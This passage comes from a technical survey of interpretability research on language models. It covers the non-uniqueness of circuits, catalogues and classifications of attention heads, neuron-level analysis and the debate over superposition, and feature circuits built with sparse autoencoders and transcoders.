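One way to address non-uniqueness is to repeat the extraction and keep only the edges that recur. The Darmstadt group recommends at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This filters out chance effects of sampling, but not a bias that every run shares. If ACDC runs its tests in a fixed order, for example, it may discard the same one of two equivalent routes every time, so the other looks like a stable core. Using a second search method helps check for such a bias. EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC, with overlaps between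 0.28 and 0.60, but its circuits also showed no consistent advantage on their own frequency band.

Transfer tests address a different error, inferring separate mechanisms from separate structures. They need the same care as any faithfulness score, since a large circuit may transfer well just because it contains several mechanisms.

A more radical reply is to give up the search for a unique circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence usually identifies an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the interventions tried so far can't tell apart. An ablation experiment supports the claim that removing a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the behaviour's only location. New kinds of intervention can narrow the class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to distinguish two iron filings that seem identical,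 only one of which is magnetised.

If the aim is only to predict or control a model, any of the competing explanations may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and note that physics also has rival formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since having one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

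What the different circuits have in common matters for classifying their components. In the XOR network, equally valid explanations gave the same neuron different logical roles, so no single label was justified. In the copying circuits, the induction heads remained while many of the edges around them changed, so their label doesn't depend on one particular extraction. Name mover 9.9 is an intermediate case, because its output justifies the name in both kinds of sentence, but a classification based on what determines where heads attend would need two descriptions of it.

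## The catalogue of attention heads and the ways of sorting them

The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists nearly forty kinds of attention head that researchers have named. Most of the names come from studies that each looked at a single task. Some names describe where a head attends, some what it writes, and others what goes wrong without it. One head can therefore have several names, and heads that share a name can differ in what they do.

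### Six more types of head

The best-known types are induction, previous-token and function-vector heads, and the classes in the indirect object circuit, which include duplicate-token heads. Gould and colleagues described successor heads in 2023, McDougall and colleagues analysed copy suppression in the same year, and Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads in 2024. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" for the tendency of language models to put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified the newest type, the membership-testing or "Bloom filter" head, in four models with up to 708 million parameters.

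| Type | Attends to | Writes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the current token | where that occurrence is | path patching on the indirect object task |
| Successor | an item in an ordered series, such as "Monday" | a higher logit for the next item, "Tuesday" | the head's weights, expressed as effects on the vocabulary |
| Copy-suppression | an earlier occurrence of a token the model is about to predict | a lower logit for that token | detailed study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small |
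| Retrieval | the relevant passage in a long text | a higher logit for the words there | ablation, after which models made up answers |
| Attention sink | the first token, whatever it is | usually very little | attention patterns in many models |
| Membership-testing | any earlier occurrence of the current token | not yet established | attention to repeated words, synonyms and new words |

An attention sink may be a head's resting state rather than its function. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) assigned a head to a class if it gave the class's target position at least 30 times as much attention as uniform attention would. By this rule, about 20% of the heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters are first-token heads, compared with 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B. These heads probably do more than attend to the first token. Induction heads also attend to the start of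 the text when they have no earlier match to attend to, so many first-token heads may have functions that the test prompts didn't trigger.

### How well membership testing holds up

A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set compactly. A query for an item in the set always returns "yes", but a query for an absent item sometimes does too, and these false positives become more common as the set grows. Balogh looked for heads in GPT-2 small that respond to earlier tokens in this way. The test sentences paired a word such as "doctor" with itself, a synonym such as "physician", or an unrelated word. Four heads gave a repeated word at least 51 times the baseline attention, while the next-highest head gave it less than three times the baseline.

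Balogh then rejected one of the four, head 3.0. In the first capacity experiment, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, which made this head look like a filter filling up. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, head 3.0 and ordinary comparison heads all attended to the earlier text for every new word, even after only five distinct tokens.

A Bloom filter with $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions (rules that assign each item to bits) has a false-positive rate of about

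$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

when it holds $n$ items. Head 1.11 had a rate of 63% with 5 distinct tokens, 97% with 20, and 100% with 50 or more. Balogh fitted the formula to these results almost perfectly, with $m$ at about 5 and $k$ at 0.86. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and only two of the five measurements were below 100%, so a close fit proves little. A real filter also can't have 0.86 hash functions. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 don't follow the formula at all. Their rates stayed at 4% or less with 180 distinct tokens, where a 64-bit filter would exceed 94%. "Membership-testing" is therefore a better name for the three heads than "Bloom filter".

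Balogh acknowledges that these heads were already known. They rank first, second and fourth among the duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small. Balogh adds that they respond to many kinds of repeated tokens, while other duplicate-token heads respond less to repeated tokens that aren't names. The heads also seem to have other functions. When Balogh replaced the outputs of the four original candidates with averages, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by 9% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13% on sentences without one.

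### Sorting by attention or by causal effect

Attention patterns are the quickest to measure. Xu's test has six classes: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (the head's own position) and local (the nearby tokens before it). The result depends somewhat on the position tested. When Xu repeated the test at five positions in the 124-million-parameter model, 11 of 14 self heads and 7 of 9 previous-token heads kept their class.

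Heads in the same class can also differ in ways the label doesn't show. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much these heads attended to the right successor in random text. When only one token matched, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored less than 0.3. Head 5.1 scored more than 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row matched. The researchers then took real text with longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

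Sorting by causal effect shows which heads a task depends on, but heads with different functions can have the same effect. Xu removed three heads with induction patterns from Pythia 1B, and accuracy on an induction task fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. Removing eight previous-token heads instead reduced it to zero, although the two groups had no heads in common. Ablation alone can't distinguish the heads that record which token came before from the heads that read that information. The starting accuracy was low, and the controls were noisy. In a larger version of the experiment, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36%.

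### Sorting by weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, classify heads without running the model. They start from each head's full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$, for example "France" and "Paris". A head's score is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to $s$:

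$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \big[\,t \in \text{top}_k(s)\,\big]$$

They usually set $k$ to 10, or to 25 for the larger vocabulary of the Llama models, and count a head as implementing the relation if its score reaches 15%. The same method detects suppression when applied to the tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads with the highest scores for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, but barely reduced performance on two other tasks. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Results were similar for successor heads, where removing the 56 top heads for the relation between a year and the next cut accuracy on that task from 92% to zero.

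In Llama-3.1 70B, the effects were often smaller. Removing 154 heads that scored for the relation between a noun and its pronoun left accuracy at 98%. The OV circuit shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it attends there or whether the model's output depends on the result. It also can't identify duplicate-token or previous-token heads, because those names describe where a head attends.

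Elhelo and Geva recovered the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, and identified 25 more heads with similar operations. These additional heads may serve other tasks, or the same task under other conditions, and a search that starts from one task would miss them.

In January 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* introduced a way of comparing heads by their weights. Each weight matrix of a head in GPT-2 small reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap, using the angles $\theta_i$ between them:

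$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 64 for identical ones, and about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for two random subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream. It scored two heads from the same class higher than two from different classes about 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the older composition score. It was clearly better at putting same-class pairs at the very top of the ranking.

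The kernel doesn't show what a head does. After noticing that head 4.7 overlapped strongly with many others, the researchers had to examine its attention pattern to find that it was an identity head, in which each position attends almost entirely to itself.

### Sorting by development and by stage

Xu also ranks heads by how they develop during training. At each checkpoint, one collects a head's outputs on many prompts and calculates the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which those outputs vary:

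$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along the $i$-th direction. A head that writes nearly the same thing for every prompt has a ratio close to 1. Xu adds up the ratio's excess over 1 across training, so heads whose output depends on the prompt's content for much of the run score highest.

In one test, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on children's stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to recall later. Between steps 400 and 800, the ratio of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to about 22. Removing these heads from the trained model reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. The measure identified different heads in each of six training runs, so a head's position in the network is a poor predictor of its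 type.

A head's training history doesn't identify its function either. In the model with 124 million parameters, induction heads passed a ratio of 15 within a 200-step window, but previous-token and self heads did so over longer periods that overlapped with that window. In models with about a billion active parameters, generic heads in the first two layers rank highest. Xu therefore uses the ratio to find specialised heads, then names them by their attention patterns. A head can also change class during training, as when an induction head becomes a function-vector head.

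Zheng and colleagues sort heads into four stages by analogy with human problem solving. In *knowledge recalling*, heads retrieve facts learned in training. *In-context identification* covers heads, such as previous-token, duplicate-token and retrieval heads, that pick out structure and relevant content in the prompt. *Latent reasoning* includes induction, successor, function-vector and S-inhibition heads. In *expression preparation*, heads strengthen or combine signals for the output.

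The scheme is a convenient index to the literature, but the boundaries between stages are loose. Zheng and colleagues put name movers and negative name movers under in-context identification, although both act directly on the output logits in the indirect object circuit and would fit expression preparation just as well. Their account of that task also includes subject, relation and amplification heads, which are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit and which other researchers had described in work on factual recall and multiple-choice questions. The four stages come from studies of human thought, and no measurement of a head determines which stage it belongs to.

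### When methods disagree about a head

Different methods give some heads different labels:

| Head | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 3.0 | duplicate-token (learned features) | attends to earlier text in general (attention at fixed length) |
| GPT-2 small, 4.7 | weak duplicate-token (learned features) | identity (attention pattern) |
| GPT-2 small, 10.7 | negative name mover (path patching) | copy-suppression (detailed study); also a high induction score |
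| Pythia-410M, L11 H14 | first-token (strongest attention pattern) | induction (second-strongest pattern, and ablation) |

Head 3.0 may attend broadly when nothing matches and favour a repeated token when one is present, which would reconcile its different labels. Wang and colleagues called it a duplicate-token head, and Kissane and colleagues found that eight of its ten main features concerned repeated tokens. Balogh ranked it only 50th of 144 heads on a duplicate-token score, but in Balogh's first test it gave repeated words 51 times the baseline attention. In another test, it responded less to a new word the more that word differed from an earlier one.

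Head 4.7 could also fit both descriptions. If an earlier head has marked a token as a repeat, a head that attends to its own position can read that mark and pass it on, so features for repeated tokens would appear in its output. Neither study tested this.

The three labels for head 10.7 may describe one mechanism. On repeated random tokens, a copy-suppression head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token that induction heads predict, which is the same position they attend to. It would therefore score highly on a test of attention while lowering the logit that an induction head raises.

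In Pythia-410M, L11 H14 gives the first token 287 times as much attention as an even spread would, and the induction target 124 times as much. A rule that assigns each head to its strongest class would classify L11 H14 as an attention sink, but removing it alone halved accuracy on Xu's induction task.

Sometimes a label fits only some of the prompts in the task it came from. Kissane and colleagues examined how one S-inhibition head, 8.6, affects name mover 9.9. When the repeated name came after "and" in the opening clause, the signal through head 8.6 lowered 9.9's attention to that name. When the repeated name came before "and", the signal instead raised 9.9's attention to the other name, which is the right answer. Eight pairs of learned features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores.

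### What share of heads has a known function

Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. Other studies count in other ways:

| Share of heads | Models | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17–19% (Xu) | three models with 124–410 million parameters | a high participation ratio in training and a clear attention pattern |
| 21% (Balogh) | GPT-2 small | membership-testing, previous-token or induction |
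| 25% (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*) | GPT-2 small | a class from the indirect object task, with some heads added by score |
| 62% (Elhelo and Geva) | GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B | a pattern in the head's strongest effects on the vocabulary |

The largest of the three models used to calculate the 17–19% figure is only about 3.3 times the size of the smallest, although Xu describes the figure as constant over an eightfold range. Xu also counted only heads near the top of the ranking, 30 of 144 in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in the largest, so the share could not exceed 21%. Its stability shows mainly that 81–93% of top-ranked heads had a recognisable attention pattern. In the smallest model, another 20% of heads passed the threshold as first-token heads but ranked too low to count. Including them would raise that model's share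 of classified heads to about 40%.

Xu also used a separate method, which counts heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds a noise level. It gave 18.1% and 18.5% for two of the models, and 25.8%, 4.7% and 27.3% for three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu concludes that the fraction holds only within a model family and a range of sizes.

The 62% comes from a much more generous criterion. For each head, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens it transforms most strongly and, for each of these, the five tokens it promotes most. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the list showed a pattern. One head, for example, maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". When checked against human judgement, GPT-4o correctly judged whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. Finding a pattern in 30 tokens doesn't show that the model uses it,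 or that it covers most of what the head does.

### How many heads have more than one function

Kissane and colleagues tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each layer's heads, joined end to end, so that the direction $d_i$ of each learned feature divides into one piece $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. A head's share of a feature is the length of its piece relative to the total:

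$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, the researchers then looked at the ten features in which it had the largest share. For 14 of the 144 heads, all ten were closely related. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

They tested one of these, head 10.2, without using learned features. It appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Ablating it increased the loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer, so the head does perform both functions.

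The 90% figure is rough. It could be too low, because a head may have a second function that doesn't appear among its top ten features. For example, the top six features of head 0.1 all concern the word "of", although the head also responds strongly to repeated tokens. The figure could also be too high, because features that look unrelated may share a pattern that the researchers overlooked.

Elhelo and Geva's figures are much lower. They grouped their 20 relations into four categories: algorithmic operations, knowledge, language and translation. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl covered more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. This method can't detect functions outside the list of relations, and it counts several unrelated functions in the same category as one. Each head may have fewer functions in larger models because those models have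 more heads. But Llama-3.1 8B also scored 11%, so the difference may come from the Llama architecture, in which groups of heads share some of their weights.

### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

One has to look at ordinary text to find out what a head does outside the task it was named for. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to do this for several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose heads that looked interesting, so the cases show how a label can mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

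Earlier work had found a head in an early layer that helps the model keep track of line width. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. Luger and colleagues found that the head has two other functions on ordinary text. It attends from the later part of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret". It also joins the two parts of a year that the tokeniser has split, such as "1" and "776" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions, which supports treating them as distinct. A stricter test would divide the head into three simpler ones and check whether together they reproduce the original.

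When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The examples had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokeniser splits in the same way. The label "line-width head" correctly described only one of the head's three functions, and a label for the year function based on typical examples would have overstated its range.

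The label "answer selection" was too narrow for a second head. Earlier work had found that this head picks out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In the cases the researchers traced, which included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

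Different features were active in each case, but the head's key weights mapped features for relevant content close together, even though those features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. Their result also bears on the 90% estimate for GPT-2 small, because someone who found features for multiple-choice answers, sentiment and dialogue in the same head could easily have counted it as polysemantic.

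A third head attends between places and people, but from "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The researchers therefore wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one that didn't belong. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

The weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends less between a country and a city when the city is in that country.

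Many examples from ordinary text didn't fit the label "odd-one-out" detector, which Luger and colleagues might have given the head if they had stopped there. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. In one example that seemed to make no sense, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a".

The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries in its place, median attention was 0.27. The example does fit the rule, but only if the rule is stated in terms of features. Luger and colleagues think the rule describes only part of what the head does with places, and a label based on the tokens it attends to would miss even that part.

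## Neurons, learned features and weights as the units to classify

The transformer's architecture only partly determines which units to classify. Attention heads have fixed boundaries, even though most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several functions. Researchers disagree about what counts as one component in the MLP layers. Some treat each neuron as a unit, some use features that a second network learns from the activations, and others divide up the weights.

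The choice of unit can greatly change the size of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B for subject-verb agreement circuits. They used the same sentences and search method with two kinds of unit, the activations of the MLP neurons and the coordinates of the vector that each MLP layer writes to the residual stream. The circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller.

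This is probably because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Nothing comparable acts on the coordinates of the layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from the whole layer. Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features had used these output coordinates, which made neurons look worse than they are.

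### The first named types of neuron

Neurons in language models looked unpromising at first. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, as Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

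Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that appear in more than one model. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models, trained from different random starting weights, over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families.

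The weights also showed what some of the neurons do. Some switch off attention heads, which they can do by directing a head's attention to the start of the text, where there is little information. Others change the model's confidence by making its probability distribution over the next token wider or narrower. A third group raises or lowers the logits of a whole set of tokens.

A catalogue of universal neurons would be short, since at least 95% of neurons had no counterpart. But the method matches neurons one to one, so it can miss features that two models divide up differently. If one model has a single neuron for cars and another has separate neurons for different makes, none of the pairs will correlate strongly.

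*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early, became more common, and mostly remained universal over the next 100,000 to 200,000 steps, especially in the later layers. Zeroing their outputs changed the model's predictions, while zeroing the non-universal neurons had very little effect. That small effect is surprising if the great majority of neurons are non-universal, as Gurnee and colleagues found. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on it.

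One can also classify neurons by their weights alone. In the simplest design, a neuron reads the residual stream $x$ along one direction and writes along another:

$$a = \text{ReLU}\left(w_{\text{in}}^{\top} x\right), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the direction a neuron detects with the direction it writes by taking the cosine between them. Suppose a neuron detects that the model is about to predict "review". If the cosine is near 1, the neuron strengthens this prediction, which the paper calls enrichment. If it is near −1, the neuron weakens the prediction, and if it is near 0, the neuron writes something unrelated to what it detected.

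Most current models use gated neurons, which read along two directions:

$$a = \text{SiLU}\left(w_{\text{gate}}^{\top} x\right)\left(w_{\text{up}}^{\top} x\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the gate's input is strongly negative, the first factor is close to zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can have large activations of either sign. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles, and different inputs can activate each one. A gated neuron's class depends on how its output direction relates to both input directions. Researchers can compute these classes for every neuron without running the model, but the classes don't show what the directions represent.

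### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Superposition is only one possible reason for a neuron to respond to unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. In one, the model has enough dimensions for all its features, but the features don't line up with the neurons. With two neurons, one feature could lie along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron helps represent both. A model could also represent features non-linearly, or use a compositional code with no separate features.

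In October 2026, Cammarata proposed a further explanation in an essay that started a wide debate. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*. In the essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, but describes the piece as informal and a working hypothesis.

Much of this evidence came from InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In small networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific cars.

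If a shortage of neurons had made the last layer hard to interpret, the retrained network should have had the same problem, because it is the same size. The retraining is therefore good evidence against that explanation for this layer. The evidence depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, although readers can browse the network and check.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. The group had assumed that later neurons recover the car feature from this combination, but none does. Cammarata had never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that they share. The original study had looked for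 a shared property and found none.

On this account, most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron begins to respond to cases related to those it already detects, and then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

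If superposition explains why a neuron responds to various things, the network could have packed its features into neurons in many almost equally good ways, so sorting neurons by what they respond to would reveal little. But if neurons grow by generalization, each neuron's various responses have a common origin, and the neuron is a reasonable unit to classify.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata considers these figures rough because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat",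 while the analysis tool examined only earlier text.

The weak point of the estimate is the word "related", since a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two contexts. The 90% figure would be more convincing if raters also judged, as a control, artificial neurons made by combining the responses of several real ones, and found those incoherent.

*Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review quoted three sceptical researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Hilton estimates that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what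 happens inside the most advanced models.

Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% estimate, because one could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata also says that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Testing neurons in a current model

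*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, appeared three weeks after that article. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero for each token. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later components came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

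Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This partly avoids the problem with "related", because the analysis groups activations by how the network produces and uses them, whether or not a reader sees a connection between the texts. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

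AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. According to its description, one neuron fires on the percent sign in discussions of the richest "1%". When a judge model used such descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, it was right 95% of the time. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easy. Few random passages concern the richest 1%, so even a vague description would rule most of them out. A harder test would include percent signs in other contexts, such as articles about inflation.

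The researchers also ran two more demanding tests of the descriptions. In the first, they ablated a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description. In the range of high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the second, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

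testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unseen behaviour, so descriptions also have to work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The same concern applies to the rise in loss, because a small average increase can hide severe damage to a rare ability.

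### A smaller share but a larger number

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the first of these tests to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

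| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person tracing the computation for one token therefore has more neurons to follow in the larger model.

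The study also counted the neurons in Goodfire's model again. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, but had removed none from a shared expert that processes every token. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

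Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, expert neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

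Counts in the hundreds of thousands are not directly comparable with the small circuits that other researchers have found, such as the agreement circuit of 18 neurons in pythia-1b, because the experiments measured different things. In Llama-3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness on agreement, roughly as many units as they needed with learned features. They tested only the contrast between singular and plural verbs, and replaced the other neurons with their averages over a dataset of agreement sentences. These averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. In the experiments that gave the larger counts, the model had to predict ordinary text with the unused neurons set to zero.

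Even a circuit with few neurons can have many connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders yield circuits

Researchers turned to learned features because they believed that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Marks and colleagues, for example, built their agreement circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE writes an activation vector $x$ as a combination of directions from its dictionary:

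$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $g$ sets negative values to zero. Training makes the error $\varepsilon$ small and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

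An SAE describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer computes them. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. Each transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another, as a neuron does, but a transcoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, and few are active at once. When researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP layer, they can multiply its weights to calculate how strongly one feature affects another.

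To find a feature circuit, researchers run a prompt and trace contributions to the model's answer back through the features. As in relevance patching, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed. They then drop weak features and connections. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, so the model seemed to work out the state as an intermediate step.

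Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using only neurons. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six, this changed the model's top answer as expected. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital.

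By changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

The agreement between two kinds of unit in two different models suggests that the intermediate steps are part of how the models work, not artifacts of the method. However, Arora and colleagues knew in advance which groups to look for, and their final account leaves out most of the 257 neurons. They also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

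### What learned features leave unexplained

Researchers who leave out the error term $\varepsilon$ study a model that behaves somewhat differently from the original, but including it gives the circuit a node that nobody can interpret. The agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues relied on such nodes.

Arora and colleagues mention two further problems that make the features hard to use as classes. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In feature absorption, a broad feature doesn't fire in some cases because a narrower feature covers them. A feature for words that begin with S might fail to fire on "short" because another feature already covers that word, and a description of the first feature would then have exceptions caused by the dictionary. Researchers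 also have to train new dictionaries, or adapt old ones, to follow a model through its training.

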